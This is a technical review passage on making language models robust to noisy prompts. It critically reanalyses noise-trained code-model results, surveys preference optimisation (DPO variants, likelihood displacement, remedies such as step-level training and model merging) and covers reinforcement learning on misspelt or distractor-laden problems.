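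Training on noise looks more useful when measured by relative degradation, but more than half of its improvement over the controls comes from lower clean scores. Relative degradation averaged 78.2% for the untouched models, 12.8% for the controls and 8.2% for the noise-trained models. Calculated from the average accuracies instead, it falls from 14.9% for the controls to 10.2% for the noise-trained models. The higher noisy score alone would lower it only to 13.1%, and the lower clean score alone would lower it to 12.0%.

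Even the half-point average gain on noisy prompts depends on counting the two versions of CodeLlama as separate models. If they count as one, the gain is 0.1 points, while the loss on clean prompts is still 0.9 points.

Liu and colleagues also used Pylint, which checks Python code for errors and poor style, to score a sample of 380 HumanEval and 383 MBPP programs written by the models. The fine-tuned models averaged 6.67 out of 10, compared with 6.00 for the models without fine-tuning. The kind and share of noise made little difference, so here too the fine-tuning itself seems to explain the improvement.

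### CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder

The full-precision CodeLlama shows the clearest trade-off. Training with noise lowered its clean score by 2.4 points, or about four problems, and raised its noisy score by 3.9 points, or about six problems. If those differences are real, the noise-trained version would solve more problems overall for users who send noisy prompts more than 38% of the time. The same calculation with the averages for all six models gives a threshold of about 65%.

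After training on noisy prompts, DeepSeek-Coder scored 1.5 points lower on clean prompts and 2.8 points lower on noisy ones, so developers would have no reason to choose the noise-trained version for either. Its relative degradation rose from 12.2% to 15.2%.

The training method might explain the difference. Accuracy on noisy prompts fell in the two models that had all their parameters adjusted, though by only 0.2 points in StarCoder-1B. It rose in all four cases with added parameters. This is weak evidence, because the pattern would arise by chance about one time in fifteen and two of the four cases are the same model.

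CodeLlama's half-precision version gives a better idea of how much these scores vary for reasons other than training noise. Before fine-tuning, the half- and full-precision versions had almost identical scores. After both were fine-tuned on the same clean data, the half-precision model scored 2.5 points higher on clean prompts and 5.9 points higher on noisy ones. Both gaps are larger than the corresponding effects of adding noise to the full-precision model's training data. The half-precision model trained on clean data also scored higher than the full-precision model trained with noise, with 37.9% against 33.0% on clean prompts and 31.3% against 29.3% on noisy ones.

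### Testing the claimed trade-off

Liu and colleagues conclude that training on noisy instructions makes models more robust but slightly lowers their performance. One point on their version of HumanEval is 1.6 problems. A single model near CodeLlama's level would have to lose about 10 points, or 17 problems, for the loss to be statistically significant if the two scores being compared were independent samples. The losses in the table are all much smaller.

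They also tested the models on 427 MBPP problems but published the pass@1 scores only in their online data package. This test is larger, but still not large enough to show an effect this small. With accuracy near 30%, two models would have to differ by about 6 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

Pooling many models could reveal a small but consistent loss, but the study's strongest statistical results compare fine-tuned models with untouched ones. One test pools 30 such pairs on clean problems ($p = 0.000016$), and another pools 120 pairs on noisy problems ($p \approx 2 \times 10^{-21}$). These results are good evidence that fine-tuning raised the scores, but they don't isolate the effect of the noise.

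Other tests do compare noise-trained models with their controls, but only on relative degradation. In groups of 24 pairs, the reduction was statistically significant after training on character-level, word-level or mixed noise, but not after training on sentence-level noise (p = 0.46). Relative degradation also falls when a model gets worse at clean problems, so these tests cannot show that the models got better at noisy ones. The 24 pairs in each group are also not independent, because they come from only six base configurations.

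The p-value that Liu and colleagues give for tests with character-level noise, $3.2 \times 10^{-10}$, must be a mistake, because the smallest value their statistical test can produce with 24 pairs is $2/2^{24}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. The test statistic they report corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.0003, so the result is still significant.

On the mixed test set, which the researchers consider the most realistic, there were only six pairs for each kind of training, and none of the improvements was significant. With six pairs, the significance test can reach the 5% level only if all six differences are in the same direction.

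For the pass@1 scores in the table, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.09 on clean prompts, where five of the six scores fell. On noisy prompts it gives about 0.47, with four scores rising, including a 0.2-point gain for StarCoder-3B, and two falling. This is some evidence of a small loss on clean prompts and almost none of a gain on noisy ones. The largest clean loss was 2.4 points, so a large average loss on these problems looks unlikely.

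### Lower degradation without higher accuracy

Liu and colleagues give the most detail for StarCoder-1B. The table's columns show the kind of noise in the model's training instructions, and the rows show the kind in the test prompts.

| Test prompts | Untouched | Control | Character | Word | Sentence | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.3 | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character noise | 2.3 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
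| Word noise | 2.9 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| Sentence noise | 3.4 | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| Mixed noise | 3.0 | 17.9 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Training on word-level noise cut relative degradation on word-level tests from 13.6% to 3.5%, but the model solved fewer problems on those tests than the control did (16.5% against 18.4%). Relative degradation fell because the model's score on clean instructions dropped by 4.2 points, more than its score on noisy ones.

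The same thing happened when Liu and colleagues trained the model on typos alone and tested it on typos. Relative degradation fell from 17.8% to 9.2%, but accuracy on prompts with typos also fell, from 17.5% to 16.8%. Since the training didn't improve that accuracy, it is hard to call the lower clean score a tradeoff for robustness.

On prompts with changed letter case, the three models trained on character-level noise (typos, swapped letters or changed case) scored 16.0% to 16.3%, compared with 14.8% for the control. All three scored below the control on prompts with typos or swapped letters.

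These results also change which kind of noise looks best for training. The StarCoder-1B trained on sentence-level noise kept more of its clean accuracy than any other version in the table and scored highest on sentence-level tests, although Liu and colleagues judged this noise the least helpful because it improved relative degradation the least. The version trained on mixed noise scored highest on character-level tests and almost matched the control on clean prompts, which supports their view that a mixture is safer than one kind of noise.

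### The share of noisy instructions and the amount of data

Liu and colleagues recommend putting noise in 50% to 70% of the training instructions. They tested shares of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, with three random selections of examples at each, as well as fully clean and fully noisy data. They saw little gain in robustness below 30%. They report that at 90% and above, robustness improved further but accuracy fell.

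That warning looks too strong, because models trained with noise in every instruction lost an average of one point in the main results, and none lost more than 2.4 points. Clean accuracy reportedly fell by less than 5 points across all shares of noisy instructions.

The full-precision CodeLlama is the best example in favor of adding noise to only a moderate share of the instructions. Its relative degradation was about 9% with noise in 70% of its instructions and 11.2% with noise in all of them, compared with 28.3% for the control. At this model's accuracy, the difference between 9% and 11% is one or two noisy problems. CodeGen-2B changed little beyond 50%, and robustness did not rise steadily with the share of noise in the other models either. Robustness also depended on which examples were randomly selected to be noisy. A share of 50% to 70% is reasonable, but the experiment does not show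 that it is the best.

The amount of training data seems to matter more, especially when there is little of it. With noise in 60% of the instructions, cutting the data to half or a quarter lowered clean accuracy by 15% to 25% and raised relative degradation by 20% to 40%. Doubling the data lowered relative degradation by 25% to 35% in four of the six cases, with little change in clean accuracy. Tripling it brought no further gain for most models and slightly lowered some scores, although CodeGen-2B continued to improve.

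Those percentages can make small changes look large. StarCoder-1B's relative degradation fell by 27% when the data doubled. If the degradation started near 12%, as with the fully noisy data, the model solved about one more noisy problem.

There was also only one clean training set, at the original size. A model trained on twice as much clean data might have improved just as much, since it would also have had twice as many training steps. The size experiment therefore cannot show whether extra data reduces the harm from the noise or improves fine-tuning whether or not the data is noisy.

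### Why the untouched models scored 3%

The untouched models' scores fell much further on noisy prompts than other experiments would suggest. *NLPerturbator* (2024) tested six code models on realistic variations in wording and found average losses of 4.8% to 6.1%, with a maximum of 21.2%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, typos, replaced words and rewording lowered an untouched DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's HumanEval score by 12% to 17%. Liu and colleagues' DeepSeek-Coder lost 59%, but it may be a different version, since its score on clean prompts was also lower.

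The group's own earlier results are even harder to reconcile with the collapse. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 work, CodeGen-2B solved 14% of clean HumanEval problems and 13% to 15% under eight of the nine kinds of noise. Under the ninth, past tense, it solved 29%, compared with about 30% on the matching clean prompts. In the fine-tuning experiment, the same model solved 14% of clean problems but only 4.7% of noisy ones.

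The misspellings that models sometimes copy into their code cannot be the main cause here. Sentence-level noise leaves the words correctly spelled, yet it cut StarCoder-1B from 15.3% to 3.4%, almost as far as character-level noise did. A change of tense should do less damage than scrambled letters, so the pattern in the 2025 MBPP results is more plausible. CodeGen-2B fell from 19% to between 9% and 12% with character-level noise, but stayed at 19% after translation into another language and back.

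A more likely cause is something else the noisy test prompts shared, such as their layout or the way the test program handled the output. Layout can greatly affect the scores of models without instruction training. In the 2025 work, changing the tabs and spaces used for indentation raised CodeLlama-7B's HumanEval score from 19% to 56%. Fine-tuning could fix such a problem by teaching a model to write complete programs in a consistent form. The Pylint results fit this explanation. Pylint found eight syntax errors in a sample of programs from the original CodeGen-2B, none in the samples from its control and its noise-trained version, and one each in the samples from versions trained on a half or a quarter of the data.

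If this explanation is right, little of the 20-point gain from ordinary fine-tuning comes from better tolerance of typos or rewording. That would also fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that instruction-trained Gemma models still lost about a third of their score on heavily misspelt mathematics problems. The comparison between controls and noise-trained models is more trustworthy because both learned from the same programs.

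### From small models to current ones

Current models have little room to improve as much as the main results show, because they have already had extensive instruction training and noise reduces their scores by far less than 78%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, typos lowered Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 94.5% to 82.3% on HumanEval and from 78.2% to 77.4% on MBPP. The drop was smaller on MBPP partly because the typos altered only about 10% of the words in its prompts, far fewer than in HumanEval prompts. Noise can have a larger effect on harder problems. On 180 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, typos lowered Qwen3-235B's score from 82.8% to 72.8%.

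For a current model, the relevant comparison in Liu and colleagues' experiment is therefore between the control and the noise-trained model. DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest model they tested, lost accuracy on both clean and noisy prompts, which is a reason for caution. But the losses amount to two or three clean problems and four or five noisy ones in one small model, so they are a poor basis for predicting how noise training would affect a model that solves nearly all of HumanEval.

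Imitating the training answers may also help a strong model less than a weak one. Fine-tuning on clean instructions raised StarCoder's scores on clean prompts by 5 to 6 points and CodeLlama's by 7 to 9, but DeepSeek-Coder's by only 2. A model that already writes better programs than those in the training data could get worse by copying them, whether or not the instructions contain noise. Reinforcement learning avoids this risk because the model learns from its own attempts.

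The results are more directly useful to developers who fine-tune small open-weight models for Python. But HumanEval covers only short, self-contained functions, and Liu and colleagues report that performance dropped noticeably in preliminary tests on Java and C++.

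## Preference optimisation and its effect on mathematics and code

CoIPO is a form of preference optimisation, but developers use DPO far more widely. Experiments with DPO show that this kind of training can affect mathematics and code even when the prompts contain no noise. Training on preferences about chat or instruction following has usually changed scores by a few points in either direction. Training on preferences between right and wrong solutions can lower scores much more, and in one experiment it cut a model's GSM8K score from 88.3% to 27.3%.

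### The alignment tax

Training a model to follow human preferences can reduce its general ability, a loss known as the alignment tax. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on human preferences to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the new model's answers, but its scores fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of the original training text back in reduced these drops. In the same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that similar training lowered small models' scores on many tests but did not lower the scores of models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

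Researchers now usually measure the tax as a difference between two test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is a model's score on a set of general tests. A positive value is a loss. In that definition, the "before" model has had no training beyond its original reading of text, so the tax includes the effect of any supervised fine-tuning that came before the preference optimisation. To find the effect of preference optimisation alone, an experimenter has to start from the model as it stood just before that step.

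The measured alignment tax also depends on what the tests cover. An average over many subjects can hide a large loss in one, and accuracy doesn't capture other kinds of damage. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that the tax should include calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its chance of being right.

### Preferences about chat and instructions

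Users often set several conditions at once, such as a length limit and a tone. If the preferred response meets more conditions overall but breaks one that the rejected response meets, DPO also teaches the model to break that condition. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, avoid this by rewriting the instruction to fit the preferred response. If that response is too long, "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words".

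They trained Meta's instruction-trained Llama-3.1 models on simulated conversations with such conditions, then tested them on mathematics and code. The table gives scores as percentages. RPO is their method, and KTO is a preference method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad instead of from compared pairs.

| Model and test | Untouched | Supervised | DPO | KTO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
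| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.5 | 86.1 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 68.3 | 68.9 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 68.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GSM8K | 94.9 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, HumanEval | 81.7 | 81.7 | 79.9 | 80.5 | 79.9 |

DPO lowered the smaller model's GSM8K score by 3.2 points, or 42 problems. That is more than the 2.7 points needed for significance if the two scores are independent samples. None of the other 15 changes is significant. With 16 comparisons, chance would produce about one significant change, so the evidence for a loss is weak.

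The smaller RPO model scored 3.8 points higher than the DPO model on GSM8K, even though it trained on about 20,000 pairs and the DPO model on only 5,000. It also followed instructions better. RPO's pairs were cleaner, so contradictory pairs may do more harm than preference optimisation itself. But RPO also requires a wider gap between responses that differ on more conditions, which could also explain the better results.

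Huang and colleagues observe that "larger models tend to incur a smaller alignment tax". Their GSM8K scores fit that pattern, since DPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score and slightly raised the 70-billion-parameter model's. Their code scores don't fit it, since after DPO the smaller model solved two fewer HumanEval problems and the larger one solved three fewer.

DPO on a narrow task gave similarly mixed results in *RoadMapper* (2026), by a team from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and other institutions. The team trained Qwen3-32B to judge research plans, using only 818 preference pairs. For most pairs, seven experts voted on ten written judgements of a plan. The judgement with the most votes became the preferred one and the runner-up the rejected one, so the two were often very similar.

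| Qwen3-32B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MBPP | LiveBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO (%) | 79.83 | 88.40 | 69.56 | 83.50 |
| After DPO (%) | 78.11 | 87.80 | 71.90 | 85.50 |
| Change (points) | −1.72 | −0.60 | +2.34 | +2.00 |

The change on MATH-500 is three problems, and the change on MBPP is ten problems out of 427, where it would have to be about 26 to be significant. Whether the GSM8K loss is significant depends on how many problems the team used. With the usual 1,319 test problems, the loss would have to reach 3.1 points to be significant. But *RoadMapper* describes GSM8K as 8,792 problems, which is the training and test sets together, and no whole number of correct answers out of 1,319 gives a score of 78.11%. If the team tested on all 8,792, the loss is about 150 problems and is significant.

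Even then, it may not be a loss of mathematical ability. It is odd for a model to solve 88% of the competition problems in MATH-500 and only 80% of the school problems in GSM8K. The test program probably marked some correct GSM8K answers as wrong, and DPO could have changed how many.

The broadest comparison of methods is in *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026). As DPO widens the gap between preferred and rejected answers, its loss flattens and the model learns less from each pair. LSC-DPO counters this by adjusting $\beta$, the factor that scales the gap, during training. Qu and colleagues first trained Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on chat with supervised fine-tuning, then compared 11 preference methods on each model using UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated chat responses. They measured any drop in accuracy from the supervised model, which isolates the effect of the preference step.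 The table shows GSM8K accuracy for some of the methods.

| Training | Llama3-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49.2 | 82.2 |
| DPO | 55.0 | 84.5 |
| LSC-DPO | 54.0 | 84.5 |
| KTO | 53.4 | 85.0 |
| CPO | 48.2 | 83.6 |
| SLiC-HF | 46.5 | 80.0 |
| ORPO | 44.4 | 67.5 |
| R-DPO | 39.6 | 84.2 |

Plain DPO raised both scores, and the 5.8-point gain for Llama is larger than chance would explain, as are Llama's gains from five other methods, including LSC-DPO. Three losses are also larger than chance would explain: Llama lost 9.6 points with R-DPO and 4.9 with ORPO, and Qwen lost 14.7 with ORPO. Qwen's average over six general tests fell by only 2.9 points with ORPO, so the average greatly understates the damage to mathematics.

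R-DPO's loss in score may come partly from the length penalty it adds to DPO. Preference optimisation often makes responses longer, and a model that writes out more of its working may solve more problems. The Ling team reported in 2025 that training with their own length penalty did worse than plain DPO, especially on mathematics and code, and suspected that hard problems need long solutions. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because R-DPO slightly raised Qwen's score.

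In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) also found that training on chat preferences helped with mathematics. They trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with four methods and reported better results on GSM8K but little effect on other reasoning tests.

Preference optimisation may weaken a model on harder requests even when its GSM8K scores are good. Qu and colleagues tested publicly released Llama3-8B models on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, many about programming. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the supervised model scored 26.4% and the DPO model 16.3%. The models trained with other preference methods also all scored below the supervised model. But these scores measure which response the judge prefers, and the benchmark does not run unit tests on the code. Qu and colleagues did not run a separate code test on the models they had trained.

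Training on preferences between programs seems to help weak models most. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026), DPO raised Llama3-8B from 37.2% to 53.0% on basic code generation. Qwen2.5-7B, which started much higher, fell from 75.9% to 74.6% on MBPP, a change that could easily be due to chance. Neither model had been instruction-tuned beforehand, so part of Llama's gain may come from learning to write programs in the expected format.

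### Preferences between right and wrong solutions

The largest losses come from training on preferences about mathematics itself, even though these preferences contain few errors because a computer can check which solutions reach the right answer.

In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) worked with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. The training problems came from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. For each problem, a model generated 32 solutions and a second model scored every step. The researchers paired each of the four best correct solutions with each of the four worst incorrect ones, giving 16 pairs.

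One study compared three ways of learning from preferences. Plain DPO raises or lowers the probability of a whole solution. Step-DPO, an earlier method, includes the correct steps in the prompt and compares only the first wrong step with a right alternative. Full-Step-DPO uses every step but gives more weight to good steps in right solutions and to bad steps in wrong ones.

| Model | Test | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
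|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| | MATH | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | GSM8K | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| | MATH | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | GSM8K | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| | MATH | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | GSM8K | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |
| | MATH | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

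Plain DPO changed the GSM8K scores by −7.0, −16.2, +0.9 and −61.0 points. All three losses are far larger than chance would explain. The damage extended to problems from outside the training sets. Qwen2's score on questions from the 2023 Chinese university entrance exam fell from 33.0% to 8.8%.

The gains from the step-level methods are much smaller. None of Step-DPO's changes in the table is significant. Full-Step-DPO's gains are significant on both tests for the Mistral and Llama models, but not for the two stronger ones. Working with steps therefore helped mainly by avoiding the collapse.

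A fall of 61 points probably means that Qwen2 stopped producing usable solutions, since a model that had only become worse at arithmetic would still solve most school problems. Xu and colleagues do not show Qwen2's outputs. They list a single set of training settings, with $\beta$ = 0.05 and one pass through the data, which may suit Full-Step-DPO better than plain DPO. For two of the models, including Qwen2, they tested versions that Step-DPO's developers had trained and released. The results show that plain DPO on right and wrong solutions can fail badly, but they do not show that it always does.

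An earlier experiment in *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) had found a gain. The researchers took the worked solutions in the GSM8K training set and made a wrong version of each step by replacing its digits at random. For Natalia's problem, the preferred step might be "48 + 24 = 72" and the rejected one "31 + 90 = 57". The prompt contained the question and all the preceding correct steps. They first trained Falcon2-11B on the correct steps with supervised fine-tuning, then on the pairs with DPO.

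The model's GSM8K score rose from 54.7% to 55.4% after supervised fine-tuning and to 58.9% after DPO. The total gain of 4.3 points is significant, but the 3.5 points from DPO alone fall just short of the 3.8 needed for significance. Using three corrupted versions of each step raised the score slightly, to 59.3%. Mistral-7B also improved.

Falcon2 scored higher when Lahlou and colleagues made the rejected steps by changing only the digits in correct ones, perhaps because the two steps then differ only where the rejected one is wrong. When a small model, Gemma-2B, wrote the rejected steps and the researchers then corrupted their digits, Falcon2 scored 53.7%, about the same as with no training. With three such steps for each correct one, it scored 51.4%.

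### How the right answer loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the relative likelihood of two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose a model solves Natalia's problem in one of three ways, and training changes their probabilities as follows.

| Solution | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right, ending in 72 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Wrong, ending in 62 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.50 | 0.83 |

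The right solution is now half as likely and the wrong one a tenth as likely, so the ratio of their probabilities has grown by a factor of five. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.616, which counts as an improvement. But probabilities must sum to one, so the probability these two solutions lost has gone to other text. If that text is also wrong, the model's accuracy has fallen from 30% to 15%.

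*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". It is benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if they are much worse. In chat, it can easily be benign, because a request for a poem has many good responses. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, so the lost probability is more likely to go to a wrong one.

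To see why training would lower the right solution at all, let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, which is a list showing how strongly each parameter affects it. Let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected answer. As *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) sets out, each step of training moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$. For a small step of size $c$, the log-probabilities change by approximately

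$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx c\,(g_w \cdot g_w - g_w \cdot g_l),$$

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx c\,(g_w \cdot g_l - g_l \cdot g_l).$$

The product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how much the two answers depend on the same parameters in the same way. If there is no such overlap, the product is zero and training makes the right answer more likely. If the overlap is large enough, making the wrong answer less likely also makes the right one less likely.

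For a model with two parameters, let $g_w = (1, 0)$, $g_l = (1.6, 1.2)$ and $c = 0.25$. Then $g_w \cdot g_w = 1$, $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.6$ and $g_l \cdot g_l = 4$. The right answer's log-probability changes by $0.25 \times (1 - 1.6) = -0.15$ and the wrong answer's by $0.25 \times (1.6 - 4) = -0.60$. The right answer becomes 14% less likely and the wrong one 45% less likely, so the gap between their log-probabilities widens, as it is meant to under DPO. Here the wrong answer has the larger gradient, which can happen when it is longer or when the model already gives it a low probability.

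Right and wrong solutions to the same problem often share correct steps. A wrong solution to Natalia's problem may correctly say that half of 48 is 24 before adding incorrectly. If the right solution words that step differently, plain DPO penalises the wrong solution's version, and the model becomes less likely to take the step in any wording.

This effect comes from shared steps that are worded differently and from steps after the solutions first differ. Identical text at the start of both solutions does not cause it, because the model gives that text the same probability in each, so its contributions to $g_w$ and $g_l$ cancel. Lahlou and colleagues avoided most of the effect because their prompts already contained the earlier steps and each pair covered only one step. This may be why such similar pairs helped their models, while whole solutions harmed three of Xu and colleagues' models.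 Neither group reports how the probabilities of correct solutions changed, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

The fall in the likelihood of preferred answers is well documented. *Gradient-Gated DPO* shows it in a small model trained on preferences about helpful and harmless chat. *DPO-Shift* (2025) shows that preferred answers also became much less likely on held-out test data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that after Llama-3-8B trained for a single pass on preferences between summaries, many of the 92,900 preferred summaries had become far less likely.

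Several of these works attribute the fall to pairs whose two answers are similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have reached this conclusion using different measures of similarity, and lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning. *Unintentional Unalignment* produced the fall with a single prompt and one-token answers, so the answers don't need to share long passages.

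### Ways to protect the right answer

Step-level preferences address the problem directly by stopping DPO from penalising correct steps in a wrong solution. The evidence for them is the contrast in Xu and colleagues' table, where Step-DPO never lowered a score on GSM8K or MATH by more than 0.8 points. It caused a larger drop on university-level science problems, where MetaMath-Mistral-7B's score fell from 10.7% to 7.0%, although with 272 problems that could be chance.

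Full-Step-DPO's advantage may come partly from how it treats solution length, not only from judging each step. Xu and colleagues describe plain DPO as the special case in which all steps have equal weight, but Full-Step-DPO's weights add up to one within each solution. With equal weights, each step of a ten-step solution would count a tenth as much as it does in plain DPO. Long solutions therefore no longer count for more than short ones, which could limit the damage from long wrong solutions even if the step scores were useless.

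Developers can also mask the text that the two answers share, so it does not count towards the loss. The Ling developers did this in an extra round of DPO meant to correct formatting. Each pair contained the same reasoning in a good and a bad format, and they masked everything except the formatting to avoid penalising valid reasoning. All seven scores they report then rose, including MATH from 80.2% to 80.6% and a set of Chinese university entrance questions from 57.1% to 63.7%. They attribute the gains to fewer formatting errors. Masked training did no visible harm, but it is unclear how much harm the mask prevented because they do not report the same training without it.

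Masking is harder to apply to ordinary pairs of solutions. Identical text before the first difference already cancels, so masking it would have no effect, and a program that looks for identical words would miss a shared step that the two solutions word differently.

A third remedy adds a term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

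The constant $\lambda$ sets the term's strength. In the example with Natalia's problem, halving the probability of the right solution adds $0.693\lambda$ to the loss, while the wider gap subtracts 0.077. The change therefore still lowers the total loss if $\lambda$ is below about 0.11, though by less than it would without the term.

The Ling developers used such a term with a weight of 0.05 when they trained on mathematics and code. Their MATH score rose from 79.0% to 80.2%, and scores on two harder sets of problems fell by less than a point. These changes are all within the range expected by chance. Xu and colleagues found much larger losses with plain DPO, but they used different models, data and settings, so the term may explain only part of the difference.

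A model can lose other abilities even when training keeps preferred answers likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied DPO with an added likelihood term and found that the term largely prevented the probability of preferred answers from falling, but the model still got worse at some tasks. The paper did not test the same training without the term, so the term's effect on those declines is unknown.

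Qu and colleagues' results are another reason for caution. CPO, SLiC-HF and ORPO combine a preference loss with a supervised one, and all three scored below plain DPO on GSM8K with both models. The supervised loss in their experiment raised the probability of preferred chat responses, which does not necessarily preserve the probability of solutions to mathematics problems. These methods also lack DPO's frozen reference model, so the supervised loss may not be the reason for their lower scores.

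*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* introduces SquaredPO, a variant of DPO with a different loss. SquaredPO limited the fall in the probability of preferred summaries, and its advantage over DPO grew with further training. These results are for summaries, and a smaller fall in probability does not necessarily mean a higher score on mathematics.

Merging takes place after training and needs no change to the loss. A developer averages the parameters of the model before and after training:

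$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

Merging the original and trained models with $\alpha$ = 0.5 moves a parameter that training raised from 0.50 to 0.62 back to 0.56. The merged model keeps part of what training added and stays closer to the original. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* reports that merging models from before and after instruction training restored calibration while accuracy held steady or improved.

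*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes models adapted to Wolof, a West African language. After adapting them, the developers used DPO on 233,804 pairs, almost all in English, to strengthen general skills including mathematics and code. To reduce forgetting, they merged the original model, the supervised version and the DPO version. Equal shares worked best for their goals as a whole, but may not be best for mathematics.

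With merging, a developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without training again, but merging reduces the benefit of the training along with the damage. For a noise-trained model, a smaller $\alpha$ could restore accuracy on clean prompts but lose some accuracy on noisy ones, so the developer would have to measure both to choose a value.

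## Reinforcement learning on noisy problems

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy a given solution to a noisy problem. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and learns from those that earn a reward. Researchers report that reinforcement learning on noisy problems raises accuracy on noisy prompts, and some report gains on clean prompts too. Their results do not yet show that models can become robust without losing ability. Researchers who tested on noisy prompts reported few scores on clean prompts for the trained models, and those who tested thoroughly on clean prompts did not add typos or distractors to their tests.

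### One update on a misspelt problem

Suppose a model attempts the misspelt version of Natalia's problem eight times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer is 72 and 0 otherwise. GRPO then gives attempt $i$ a weight $A_i$, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three attempts are right, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

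| Final answer | Likely mistake | Attempts | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | None | 3 | +1.29 |
| 96 | Missed the word "half" | 3 | −0.77 |
| 24 | Counted only May | 1 | −0.77 |
| 144 | Doubled instead of halving | 1 | −0.77 |

Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. A simplified model shows the effect. If these four answers were the only possible ones, and the model gave each a probability $p_k$ equal to its share of the attempts, one update of size $\eta$ would give

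$$p_k' \propto p_k \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{8}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{answer } k} A_i\right).$$

With $\eta$ = 0.3, the probability of 72 rises from 37.5% to 42.5%, that of 96 falls from 37.5% to 33.7%, and the other two each fall from 12.5% to 11.9%. Real updates are much smaller. GRPO also stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far, typically by 20%, from its value when the model wrote the attempt.

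Supervised fine-tuning on the same problem would train the model to reproduce the exact wording of one solution. With reinforcement learning, three differently worded solutions can all count as right, and the model also becomes less likely to repeat its own misreading. The attempt that stopped at 24 becomes less likely even though its calculation is correct, but the three right attempts contain the same calculation, and reinforcing them makes that calculation more likely.

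Noise also changes which problems a model can learn from. If the model solves the clean version of a problem in all eight attempts, every weight is zero and it learns nothing. Typos that cut this to three successes make the problem useful practice. On a hard problem, the same typos might cut one success to none, and the model would then learn nothing. Training on noisy problems could therefore leave a model weaker on hard mathematics than clean training would, simply because it got less practice on hard problems.

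As in supervised training, a model can learn to invent numbers when noise removes information from the prompt. If the prompt leaves out the 48 and one of eight attempts still reaches 72 by guessing, that attempt gets a weight of +2.65.

### Distractors before the question

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) studied much larger amounts of noise than typos. They placed irrelevant text before questions from 11 existing tests of reasoning, tool use, answering from documents, and behaviour such as social bias. The text was a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", which is a passage on a topic similar to the question's that does not help to answer it. Most of these distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens, but those for mathematics were much shorter.

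The mathematics test was AIME 2025, a set of 30 American competition problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.7% on the clean problems and 81% to 83% with distractors. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, scored 76.0% on the clean problems, about 70% with random text, and 41.4% with hard negatives.

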